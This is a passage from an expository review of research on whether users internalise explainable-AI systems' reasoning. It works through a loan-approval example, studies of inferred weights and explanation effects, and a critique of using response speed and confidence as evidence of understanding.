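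A simplified explanation can therefore teach a useful model if it keeps the factors that matter for the user's task and the user knows roughly where the explanation stops applying. In the heatmap experiment, about as many people described the right pattern with 85% coverage as with 100%, which offers some support for tolerating small errors. But the comparison of test accuracy at the two coverage levels was inconclusive, so we can't conclude that an error of this size is harmless.

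The bank's rule that the system approves incomes of at least 3 might be good enough for estimating how many applications will succeed, if few applicants have the combinations of income and debt for which it fails. It wouldn't help an officer advise the applicant with income 3 and debt 4, because it wrongly predicts approval and gives the officer no reason to suggest paying off some debt. "Income counts for more than debt, and debt counts against you" is also a simplification, and it omits the threshold, but it would help the officer give useful advice.

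## Working out a user's rule from the decisions they make

A loan officer who has learned that debt counts against applicants should approve fewer people with high debts. The officer's decisions are therefore evidence of what they have learned, even if they never describe the system or answer a question about it. A researcher can collect many decisions, estimate how much weight the officer gives each piece of information, and compare those weights with the system's.

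### Estimating one officer's weights

Suppose an officer approves every applicant with an income of at least 3 and ignores debt. The researcher presents one applicant with each of the 25 combinations of income and debt, without the system's recommendation, and records 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Linear regression then finds the values of a, b and c that bring this formula closest to the officer's decisions:

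decision ≈ a + b × income + c × debt

For this officer, b is 0.30 and c is 0. Each extra point of income raises the officer's approval rate by about 30 percentage points, and extra debt makes no difference. Real officers make mistakes, so the weight on debt would usually be near zero rather than exactly zero. If this officer mistakenly rejected the applicant with income 3 and debt 5, c would be −0.04.

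The researcher can do the same calculation for the system and for users with other beliefs about it:

| Whose decisions | Weight on income | Weight on debt |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| User who ignores debt | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| User who compares income directly with debt | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| User with the right formula but too low a threshold | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| User who has memorised the 25 answers | 0.28 | −0.10 |

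The system's formula gives income exactly twice the weight of debt, but the system's weights in this table have a ratio of nearly 3 to 1 because the regression fits a straight line to yes-or-no decisions. A fair comparison therefore uses the same regression for the officer's decisions and the system's.

Weights can distinguish users who have the same agreement score. The user who ignores debt and the user who compares it directly with income both agree with the system 88% of the time, but their weights on debt are 0 and −0.20, respectively. However, the user who has memorised the answers has exactly the same weights as the system, despite not considering any of the factors.

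The choice of applicants also matters. If debt always fell as income rose, with applicants at income 1 having debt 5, those at income 2 having debt 4, and so on, an officer who looked only at income could make the same decisions as one who looked only at debt, and no calculation could tell them apart. A weight near zero can also result from a more complicated belief. An officer might count debt against low earners but treat it as a good sign in high earners, and the two effects could cancel out.

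### Teaching managers a system's weights

Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009), in *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, used inferred weights to study why managers avoid systems that would improve their decisions. They argued that users feel unsure about a system's advice when they do not understand the reasons for it, and that the system should therefore help them internalise its reasoning. This takes effort from the user and guidance from the system.

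An earlier working paper, *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems* (2006), describes their experiment in detail. Participants played the marketing manager of a charity and decided which past donors to write to. They rated 20 donors from 0 to 100 based on each donor's age and how recently, how often and how much the donor had given. The researchers then regressed each participant's ratings on these characteristics to estimate how much weight the participant gave each one. They preferred this to asking participants about their thinking, because people's reports of their own mental processes can be biased. They arranged the donors' characteristics so that no two had a correlation above 0.15, which let them estimate each weight separately.

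The system's formula, with each characteristic rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was:

attractiveness = 20 − 20 × time since last donation + 40 × frequency + 10 × amount + 30 × age

To measure how far a participant was from the system, the researchers squared the difference between the two weights for each characteristic, multiplied it by the characteristic's importance, added up the results and took the square root:

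distance = √(sum of importance × (participant's weight − system's weight)²)

A participant who was wrong by 10 about frequency and right about everything else would have a distance of √(40 × 10²), or about 63. The same error about the amount given would produce a distance of √(10 × 10²), or about 32, because the amount matters less.

Participants practised on the same 20 donors for ten rounds, then rated them once more for a campaign that affected their pay. Finally, they rated 20 new donors without the system. The researchers defined "deep learning" as how much a participant's distance fell between the first practice round and the new donors, and "shallow learning" as how much it rose again when the participant moved to the new donors. If a participant's distance was 80 in the first round, 30 at the end of practice and 50 for the new donors, deep learning would be 30 and shallow learning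 20.

After each practice round, all participants saw the revenue a campaign based on their ratings would earn. Some also saw the highest possible revenue, such as $99,934 compared with their own $76,654. Others received corrections, such as a message that they were greatly overestimating the importance of frequency. Another group received both.

The two kinds of feedback together brought participants' weights closer to the system's, but either kind alone had little effect. Kayande and colleagues had predicted this. Knowing how much better they could do motivates people to try harder but doesn't tell them what to change. Corrections do, but people can follow them without working out why, so the improvement disappears when the feedback stops. Participants who learned more deeply also rated the system more highly.

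This is good evidence that participants learned something they could use without the system, but it is less clear what they learned about. The working paper defines a mental model as a person's picture of how much various factors influence a market or an individual's behaviour, which in this study means a model of donors rather than of the software. The researchers also gave the system the same weights as the formula that determined who would donate, so anyone who learned what makes people donate would weight the factors more like the system did, whether or not they knew how it worked.

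### When explanations change people's own judgement

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested whether explanations still affect how people weigh information once the explanations are gone. In their first study, 607 members of the public played an investment game. In each round, they could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger. If the borrower repaid, the participant ended up with 20 units, and if not, with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Participants saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

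Participants made 10 decisions alone, then 20 about other borrowers with predictions from an AI system, and then repeated the original 10 without help. One group saw only the system's predictions. The other also saw bars, calculated with LIME, that showed how each characteristic contributed to the prediction. Participants were not told during the study whether borrowers had repaid, so they could not learn from results. The table shows how the bars changed the size of participants' weights, beyond any effect of the predictions.

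| Characteristic | What the bars showed | Change while the bars were visible | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −45% | No significant change |

Predictions alone produced no significant lasting changes, so the explanations had taught participants something the predictions had not. But participants learned selectively. At the start, they relied on agreeableness far more than on anything else. They gave it less weight while the bars showed that it hardly mattered, then went back to relying on it heavily. Bauer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and discount information that does not.

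The new weights made participants' decisions worse. In the last ten rounds, participants who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The problem was mainly in decisions about highly competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that such a borrower would repay, participants with explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the other group. They had learned from the explanations that competitiveness counted against a borrower, but they had not adopted the system's rule, because they did not allow for other characteristics that outweighed competitiveness in its calculation.

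In the second study, 153 real-estate experts with an average of 13.8 years in the industry stated their weights directly. They used sliders to show how many euros per square metre three features added to or took off an apartment's asking price: its city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether it had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then estimated prices for eight apartments and set the sliders again. Experts who saw explanations, this time SHAP values in euros, changed their settings by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help.

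These direct measurements let Bauer and colleagues test for confirmation bias more precisely. When experts were confident in a belief and the explanation agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, each extra €100 in the explanation went with an increase of about €45 in their later estimate of the feature's effect. When the explanation disagreed, the increase was only about €15. When experts were less confident, agreement made no significant difference.

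Finally, the experts priced one apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the system had not been trained on data from there. The earlier explanations had shown that a high share of Green voters added about €650 per square metre in Frankfurt and Cologne, while a low share subtracted about €610.

| Help with the earlier apartments | Average estimate per square metre, few Green voters | Average estimate per square metre, many Green voters |
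|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Explanations significantly lowered the experts' estimates for districts with few Green voters. They also appeared to raise estimates for districts with many, but this effect was significant only at the 10% level. The experts who had changed their beliefs about Green voters the most accounted for the overall pattern.

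The Chemnitz estimates also suggest that the explanations changed the experts' beliefs about housing, not only about the software. The experts made these estimates without the software, so if they had learned only that it associated Green voters with high prices, they would have had no reason to apply that pattern. An accurate explanation of a system can therefore give users false beliefs about the world if they apply it to places or people the system was never meant to cover. In this case, though, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how close their estimates were to actual prices.

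### Simulating the steps of a user's reasoning

A regression estimates how much each piece of information affects a person's decisions, but not how the person reasons with it. To study that reasoning, researchers can build a cognitive model, a program that imitates it step by step, including limits such as forgetting. They write a version for each strategy people might use and look for the one whose choices best match a particular person's.

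In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a cognitive model called CoXAM. They listened to 24 students think aloud to identify their strategies, then collected decisions from 340 people online. Participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. The researchers labelled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not use what they knew about good wine or poisonous mushrooms. The participants' choices are therefore better evidence of how they understood the system than choices about which borrowers to trust.

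One group saw weights, which they could multiply by the attribute values and add up. Another saw a decision tree of rules, and a third saw weights on some trials and rules on others. Both kinds of explanation were simplified versions of the network and matched its output for 90% of the cases. Participants made 40 predictions with feedback, then tried 40 times to change the network's output by altering one attribute. They could see the explanation on some trials but not others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report 27,600 trials in total, although 340 people with 80 trials each would make 27,200.

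Participants predicted outputs less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them. With the tree in view, they correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. Without it, they correctly predicted 63.9% for both. People who had learned from weights did not do significantly worse when the weights were hidden, which the researchers take as a sign that weights are easier to internalise.

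The wine results support this interpretation better than the mushroom results do. With the weights hidden, participants still predicted 72.3% of the outputs for wines, significantly more than those who had learned from rules. For mushrooms, they predicted only 65.6% even with the weights visible, so hiding the weights had less benefit to remove. Participants also received feedback after every prediction, and every group had explanations at some point, so some of what they remembered may have come from the feedback. The researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so the results apply only to people who could understand the explanations.

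CoXAM includes three strategies for predicting the network's output. Someone following the tree compares an attribute with the threshold at each branch. Someone making a rough calculation multiplies the most important attributes by their weights and adds the results. Someone judging by impression remembers roughly how strongly each attribute counts for or against a class, without doing any arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy and time of each strategy in CoXAM's simulations.

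| Strategy | Wines, explanation visible | Wines, explanation hidden | Mushrooms, explanation visible | Mushrooms, explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the tree | 72.1%, 8.7 s | 65.5%, 8.3 s | 74.6%, 9.2 s | 63.2%, 8.9 s |
| Rough calculation | 48.6%, 11.4 s | 49.1%, 9.4 s | 64.6%, 11.0 s | 60.9%, 10.7 s |
| Judging by impression | 75.5%, 11.2 s | 73.5%, 11.0 s | 49.4%, 11.2 s | 56.1%, 12.3 s |

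No strategy was best for both wines and mushrooms. Judging by impression worked well for wines whether or not the weights were visible, but was close to guessing for mushrooms. Following the tree from memory was slightly faster than reading it, but less accurate.

The researchers estimated the times rather than measuring how long people took. They assumed that reading each item takes one second and each calculation takes two, then added a decision time from drift-diffusion equations, which treat a choice as evidence building up to a limit. They wanted only a rough comparison between strategies, so the table cannot show that people who followed the tree answered faster.

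The simulations also suggest that some choices reflect habit more than belief. When asked to change the network's output, participants often repeated an earlier change, such as increasing a wine's alcohol content, without checking that it suited the new case. In the CoXAM simulation that best matched people using rules, this happened on about 43% of trials. Someone who analysed only the choices might conclude that these participants thought alcohol was especially important to the network, when they were just saving effort.

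CoXAM reproduced participants' average prediction accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, but the researchers had fitted it to those same participants' answers. Other models might fit equally well, as Rouse and Morris warned about this method.

### Who goes on using an explanation

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes the same researchers' second model, which covers explanations that use feature weights for one case at a time. In the experiment, 335 people predicted a system's output from five attributes. One group saw bars showing how strongly each attribute counted for or against an output, another saw each attribute's importance but not its direction, and a third saw no explanations. Once the explanations were removed, participants who had practised with them generally predicted better than those who had never seen any. This suggests that the explanations taught participants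 something they could not learn from feedback alone, a question the CoXAM experiment left open.

CoAX then matched each participant to a strategy. When the directional bars were visible, everyone who did not appear to be guessing matched the strategy of adding them up. The results with the bars hidden are better evidence of what people had learned. Depending on the data, between 32% and 65% of participants still seemed to estimate each attribute's contribution and add them up. The rest matched the strategy of people who had never seen an explanation, which was to pick a few attributes that seemed to matter and compare the case with earlier ones.

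Between 22% and 35% of the people who saw importance without direction seemed to ignore the explanation even while it was on the screen, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

CoAX can identify only the strategies its designers included, which came from interviews with 20 students. Random guessing was the best match for about 14% of participants, but some of them may have been using a strategy that was not on the list. The researchers also inferred each participant's strategy from just 18 predictions at a time, which is few when different strategies often lead to the same answer.

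Bin Rawshan and colleagues also compared CoAX with standard machine-learning programs that were not designed to imitate human thought. They used a score that penalises models for each extra adjustable parameter, so lower is better. For participants who saw directional bars, two of the standard programs scored 21.3 and 22.3, better than CoAX's 25.7. CoAX did slightly better than the standard programs for the other two groups.

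### Using a system's weights without knowing them

An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have weights of 0.28 on income and −0.10 on debt, the same as the system's. This is why Kayande and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues measured what people did once they no longer had the system's help. But even without the recommendation in view, an officer's decisions may not accurately reflect what the officer knows about the system.

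Suppose an experienced officer knows that the system counts debt against applicants but thinks this is unfair to people with student loans. If the officer ignores debt when deciding alone, the regression gives it a weight of zero, just as it would if the officer had never noticed the system using it. Similarly, the participants who went back to relying on agreeableness may have remembered that the system gave it little importance, but disagreed.

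A newcomer from another bank could produce the opposite error. After years of seeing which customers repay, they might weight income and debt the same way the system does without ever having used it.

Researchers could reduce these errors by giving people two tasks: deciding which applicants deserve a loan, and predicting which ones the system would approve. A separate regression for each task would show that the officer who objects to the rule gives debt no weight when deciding but the correct weight when predicting. It might not expose the newcomer, who could score well on both tasks just by assuming that the system uses the same weights they do. Detecting that assumption would require a system whose weights differ from those people learn from experience, such as one that penalises debt more heavily than repayment records justify. The newcomer would then predict too many approvals for applicants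 with high debts, while someone who had learned how the system works would not.

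## The argument that confidence and speed show internalisation

An officer who has learned how the bank's system weighs income and debt should be able to say almost at once what it will do with an applicant, and feel sure of the answer. Software can record response time, from seeing a case to answering, without interrupting the officer's work, and a confidence rating takes only one more click. It is tempting to treat quick, confident answers as proof of internalisation, meaning that the officer can apply the rule without the explanation in view. The argument has three steps:

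1. A user who has learned the rule has less to work out when a new case appears.
2. Having less to work out makes the user's answers faster and more confident.
3. A user who gives fast, confident answers has therefore learned the rule.

The first two steps go from a cause to its effects, but the last step goes from the effects, speed and confidence, back to the cause, internalisation. That inference would be certain only if nothing else made people fast and confident. Otherwise, its strength depends on how common the other causes are.

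Suppose 50 of a bank's 100 officers have learned the rule, and 40 of those 50 answer quickly and confidently. If 30 of the other 50 also do, 40 of the 70 quick, confident officers (57%) have learned the rule, slightly more than the 50% in the whole group. If only 5 of the other 50 do, 40 of the 45 quick, confident officers (89%) have learned it.

### Who makes the argument

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) state the argument most clearly in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposing that "faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding". In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) start from the converse, that intuitive understanding leads to fast and accurate decisions, and then use speed and accuracy to measure how well an explanation conveys understanding.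 *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) repeats the idea that how fast and accurately people decide reflects their understanding of a system's rules.

Other researchers use the same measures without arguing that they show internalisation. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) measures response time, accuracy and satisfaction, on the grounds that these matter in most tasks. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) compares explanations by how well people predict a neural network's output, how confident they are and how long they take.

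All of these researchers also measured accuracy, so none relied on speed and confidence alone. They wrote about "understanding" or "interpretability" rather than internalisation. Kayande and colleagues did link internalisation to confidence, but even if users who lack it tend to feel unsure of a system's advice, some confident users may still lack it.

Schmidt and Biessmann's own experiment shows that speed can be a poor measure of how well users know a system. Crowdworkers sorted book descriptions into nine categories or judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A model had already classified each text. Some workers saw the plain text, while others saw it with three words highlighted that mattered to the model's classification. The researchers chose the words with either LIME or COVAR, a simpler method based on which words tend to occur with each classification.

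They combined speed and agreement with the model into one score, the information transfer rate:

information transfer rate = mutual information between the worker's labels and the model's / average response time

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one set of labels helps to predict the other. The table shows the results for film reviews.

| Highlighted words | Workers' accuracy | Average time | Information transfer rate |
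|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 8.9 s | 0.020 bits per second |
| Chosen with LIME | 81.7% | 7.2 s | 0.045 bits per second |
| Chosen with COVAR | 84.5% | 6.7 s | 0.072 bits per second |

Highlighting made workers faster and more accurate, but they saw none of the model's classifications, so they had little reason to form any picture of how it worked. A highlighted word such as "dreadful" makes a negative review easier to recognise, whether a person or a model chose it. With COVAR's highlights, the workers' labels shared more information with the model's classifications than with the correct ones (a ratio of about 1.2), which Schmidt and Biessmann interpret as a bias towards the model even when it was wrong.

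Biessmann and Refiano's measure of confidence has a similar problem. Their 62 participants judged whether faces were angry or happy as the researchers revealed more of each picture, starting with the parts that mattered most to a computer vision model. The researchers treated "I don't know" as low confidence. Participants gave this answer 64% of the time when they could see 6% of the picture, and never when they could see 60%. They became more confident because they could see more of the face, and they didn't need to know anything about the model for that to happen. Biessmann and Refiano also warn that people who quickly follow a model's wrong predictions trust it too much.

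### Tables, trees and rules

A better-known source of support is an experiment by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They compared several ways of presenting a classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into groups. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, and a decision tree asks about one condition at a time. The other formats were ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, which can combine several attributes in one condition. The loan system's formula, 2 × income − debt, would fit in an oblique rule. As a decision table, the system looks like this:

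| Income | Debt | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Reject |
| 2 | 1 | Approve |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | Reject |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | Approve |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Reject |
| 4 or 5 | Any | Approve |

Huysmans and colleagues asked participants to classify cases, check whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judge whether two classifiers were equivalent. People who used decision tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and participants also voted tables the easiest format to use. According to *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, a later survey design that built on this work, larger classifiers led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers.

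Accuracy, speed and confidence rose and fell together, as the argument's second step predicts. The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, so habit is unlikely to explain the advantage of tables. But a format can be quick to consult without being easy to learn. A loan officer can look up the right answer for any of the 25 combinations of scores in a few seconds, but the table does not state that the system gives income twice the weight of debt. The officer could use it quickly and confidently for years without discovering this.

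In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied what makes one tree easier to use than another. They treated shorter times and more correct answers as signs of a more comprehensible tree. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, using attributes like whether the animal has feathers. Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 completed all 98 questions. The table shows the results for the four tasks that had right and wrong answers.

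| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which attributes would have to change to put the animal in a different class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Participants also tended to rate the questions that took longer as more difficult and to answer fewer of them correctly. Time depended most on how far down the tree they had to read. When they classified animals, reading one level further significantly increased their time in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not affect their accuracy. The tree stayed on the screen, so the extra time probably came from following more branches rather than from knowing less about the tree.

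Some of the differences in time had even less to do with understanding. The task about changing attributes took longer partly because participants had to click once for each level of the tree. After each task, participants also saw how they compared with the best, average and worst performers. Some said afterwards that this turned the survey into a competition, which could lead people to answer faster without understanding the system any better.

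Experts in data mining used classification trees to classify animals about 2 seconds faster than students, with a third of the students' error rate. This is good evidence that knowledge can make people both faster and more accurate. But the experts had no more experience than the students of these particular trees, so their advantage came from experience of reading trees in general. Piltaver and colleagues came closest to asking about internalisation with a rating-scale option stating that the participant could easily remember the tree and explain it without looking at it, but they did not test this by hiding the tree.

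Speed can also change when accuracy does not. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), more complex explanations generally made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy. Judged by time alone, the simpler explanations would seem to have produced better understanding.

### Choosing uninhabited vehicles

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides evidence from a more realistic decision-support system. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, such as a drone and a boat. They had to consider travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain. A system recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

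For half of the missions, the display showed only how much importance the system assigned to each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the system had calculated each vehicle's scores and which vehicle it rated better on each factor. Participants could use the fuller display to catch mistakes. For example, if the system had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol would be missing from its calculation.

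| | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong recommendations | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for correct decisions | 11.67 s | 10.68 s |

The detailed display made people faster and more accurate, as we would expect if they had learned the system's reasoning. However, it also showed them the finished calculations, which are faster to read than to do. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from accepting more of the correct recommendations. Better knowledge of how the system calculated its scores should also have helped participants reject wrong recommendations, but the rejection rate for these rose only from 72% to 73%, which was not significant. Tatasciore and colleagues did find that participants became better overall at distinguishing correct from wrong recommendations, and also more inclined to agree with the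 system.

Half the participants also saw a label stating whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They decided faster when the label read "highly confident", and they rejected only 64% of wrong recommendations, compared with 74% when it read "somewhat confident". Relying more on the "highly confident" recommendations was partly sensible, because participants knew that these were right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. But the label changed how fast the same participants decided from one mission to the next, although their knowledge of the system stayed the same.

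In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used a similar task with 142 students to separate the effect of the extra information from that of the recommendations. Extra information made decisions faster, but it significantly improved accuracy only when participants also received recommendations. Yet the recommendations made participants worse at noticing when the information itself was wrong. If the extra information had helped mainly by teaching people how the system worked, they should have become better at spotting its errors as well as faster at making decisions.

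Transparency often makes people faster, but not always. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis in which greater transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on the system. In a ship-identification task described in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, transparency changed neither accuracy nor the number of steps people took before deciding. Participants who took more steps, and therefore more time, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), so a researcher who used speed to identify the best-informed people would often have picked the wrong ones.

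### Why knowledge and haste look alike

The drift-diffusion model shows how knowledge can make people faster and why speed is still ambiguous evidence of internalisation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used its equations to estimate how long CoXAM's strategies take.

In a prediction test, evidence builds up until it reaches +a, the limit for the correct answer, or −a, the limit for the wrong one. It starts at 0 and moves at an average rate of v towards the correct answer, with random noise that can push it either way. Better knowledge gives a higher v, because each moment of thought provides clearer evidence. Greater caution gives a higher a, because the person waits for more evidence before answering. With the noise set to 1, the equations in Stone (2014), in *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance*, become:

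accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here e is about 2.718, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. A person's full response time also includes reading the case and pressing a key. The times below are in the model's units, not seconds.

| User | v | a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule well and is careful | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
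| Knows the rule less well and is careful | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Knows the rule well but is hasty | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Has a false belief and is careful | −1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |

The first two rows support the forward part of the argument, since the careful user with better knowledge is both faster and more accurate than the other careful user. But doubling v reduces the decision time by only 18%, while halving a reduces it by 70%. A researcher who recorded only response times would conclude that the hasty user understood the system best, although that user knows no more than the careful user in the first row and makes more than twice as many mistakes. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of this kind, also reports that waiting for more evidence generally makes people slower but more accurate.

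Speed is more informative when the researcher also knows the accuracy. The careful user with v = 0.5 and the hasty user are both right 73% of the time, but the hasty one needs a quarter of the time and does know more. Researchers who use the model therefore record both speed and accuracy for every decision, as *The diffusion model visualizer* explains, and can then estimate knowledge and caution separately.

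Schmidt and Biessmann's information transfer rate, which divides agreement by time, achieves some of this. If the system gives each of its two outputs equally often and only decision time counts, the two users who know the rule well get similar scores, 0.62 for the careful one and 0.69 for the hasty one, while the user who knows less gets 0.17. But the user with the false belief also gets 0.62, because answers that are nearly always wrong are as informative about the system's outputs as answers that are nearly always right.

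The user with the false belief is the greatest problem for the argument. The equation for decision time gives the same result for v = −1 as for v = 1, so strong evidence for the wrong answer produces a decision as fast as equally strong evidence for the right one. An officer who believes that the system ignores debt would predict an approval for the applicant with income 3 and debt 4 as quickly as a better-informed colleague would predict a rejection.

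That officer would probably feel just as sure. The equations do not include confidence, but Zhou, Goh and colleagues (2025) note in *Response duration* that people typically take less time over judgements that are easier, more accurate and more confident. In their three experiments, people also held the response key down for longer when they were less confident. If confidence depends on how easily an answer comes to mind, it will accompany any strong belief about the system, including a false one.

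### Starting close to agreement

In the description so far, people start midway between the two answers. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that people who are used to fluent AI systems start close to accepting the system's suggestion, and so need very little evidence to accept it. The paper proposes measuring this with a drift-diffusion model but reports no such measurements.

The model shows how large the effect could be. Let +1 now stand for accepting a recommendation and −1 for rejecting it. Suppose a user with v = 0.5 starts at 0.8. This user accepts 97% of correct recommendations but rejects only 21% of wrong ones. If 75% of recommendations are correct, as in the vehicle experiment, the user is right 78% of the time and takes 0.31 per decision on average. A user with the same knowledge and caution who started at 0 would be right 73% of the time and take 0.92 on average.

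In this example, a tendency to agree makes the user three times as fast and slightly more accurate without improving their knowledge. Accuracy and speed together are therefore not enough to show internalisation if the system is usually right and the user can see its recommendation. The researcher also has to count how often the user rejects wrong recommendations.

People can also treat the recommendation itself as evidence. *Automated decision aids* reports an experiment in which researchers fitted a model of this kind to people's choices and response times. People accumulated evidence directly from the advice of a highly reliable aid, but mostly treated a less reliable aid as an advisor. Those who trusted the aid more tended to draw more evidence directly from it. Someone who uses advice as evidence can have a high v, and answer quickly and accurately, without knowing anything about how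 the aid works.

### What to measure alongside speed and confidence

The researcher first needs to know whether the officer's answers are right, especially on cases where plausible beliefs about the system lead to different answers, such as the applicant with income 3 and debt 4. When the officer gets one of these cases wrong, a slow, unsure answer suggests missing information, while a fast, confident one suggests a false belief that needs correcting.

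The researcher also has to remove the explanation and the recommendation before the test. A 2018 paper by Muggleton and colleagues builds this condition into its definition of comprehensibility, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces. A program is comprehensible to the extent that people can classify new cases accurately after studying it briefly and "without further sight" of it, so they cannot raise their scores by looking things up. A separate definition, of inspection time, covers only how long people study the program before they use it, so fast answers cannot make a program count as more comprehensible.

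*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) adds a comparison with people who study only examples, to isolate what the explanation taught. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people who learned from an explanation sometimes did worse on new cases than they would have without it. The researchers suggest this happens when the explanation is complex and its steps are hard to carry out mentally. Such harm would be easy to miss in a test that left the explanation on the screen.

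A user who passes a test of this kind does not also have to be fast. An officer who slowly calculates 2 × 3 − 4 from memory and predicts a rejection has internalised the rule, while one who has memorised all 25 answers may reply instantly without knowing the rule. Suppose two officers predict correctly for applicants with a debt of 6, whom the memorised list does not cover. If one takes 2 seconds and the other takes 12, the difference probably reflects how much they have practised applying the rule.

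## Evidence that people can be fast and confident without understanding

The officer is fast and confident because of a false belief that the bank's system ignores debt. People can also be fast and confident for reasons that don't involve any belief about the system. They may feel confident because they answered quickly, or answer quickly because they skipped the explanation. Researchers have studied several of these causes, but few also tested what people knew about the system.

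### How speed produces confidence

Psychologists call the ease with which an answer comes to mind its fluency, and they often measure it by response time. People tend to treat fluency as a sign that they are right, which is often reasonable because they usually recall what they know well faster than what they half remember. But in research on problem solving by Rakefet Ackerman and colleagues, people were more confident in their quick answers even when speed did not predict correctness.

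Ackerman and Koriat (2011), in *Response Latency as a Predictor of the Accuracy of Children's Reports*, measured how much of confidence's ability to predict accuracy comes from response speed. In three experiments, 160 schoolchildren aged about 7 to 11 memorised which pictured child had done what, or watched a slideshow about a family. They then answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The experiments did not involve a decision-support system, but the researchers recorded confidence, response time and accuracy for every answer, which most studies of explanations do not do.

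The children were more confident in answers they had given quickly. In the first experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged about 0.5, and it fell to 0.36 after controlling for response time. In the other two experiments, it fell from between 0.45 and 0.61 to between 0.36 and 0.47. Response time therefore accounted for part of the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

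Adults' confidence and response time also correlate closely in many kinds of decision. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, describe two competing explanations. One is that the time people take directly influences how sure they feel, which is the kind of influence stated in the paper's title. The other is that weighing the evidence produces both the response time and the confidence. On either explanation, speed and confidence are not independent signs of knowledge.

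Suppose, for example, that 50 of a bank's 100 officers have learned the system's rule, and that 80% of those 50 answer quickly, compared with 40% of the others. Of the 60 quick officers, 40 have learned the rule (67%). If confidence were a separate sign, just as good as speed and independent of it, 32 officers who had learned the rule and 8 who had not would be both quick and confident. The researcher could then be 80% sure that any one of these 40 had learned the rule. But if officers feel confident because they answered quickly, the quick officers and the confident officers are the same 60 people, and the figure stays at 67%.

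### Skipping the explanation

Users can also save time by not reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare ways of presenting explanations, but found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis each judged whether 15 university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They made a first choice alone, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

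When the suggestion agreed with their first choice, participants made their final choice in 54% of the time they took when it disagreed. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation.

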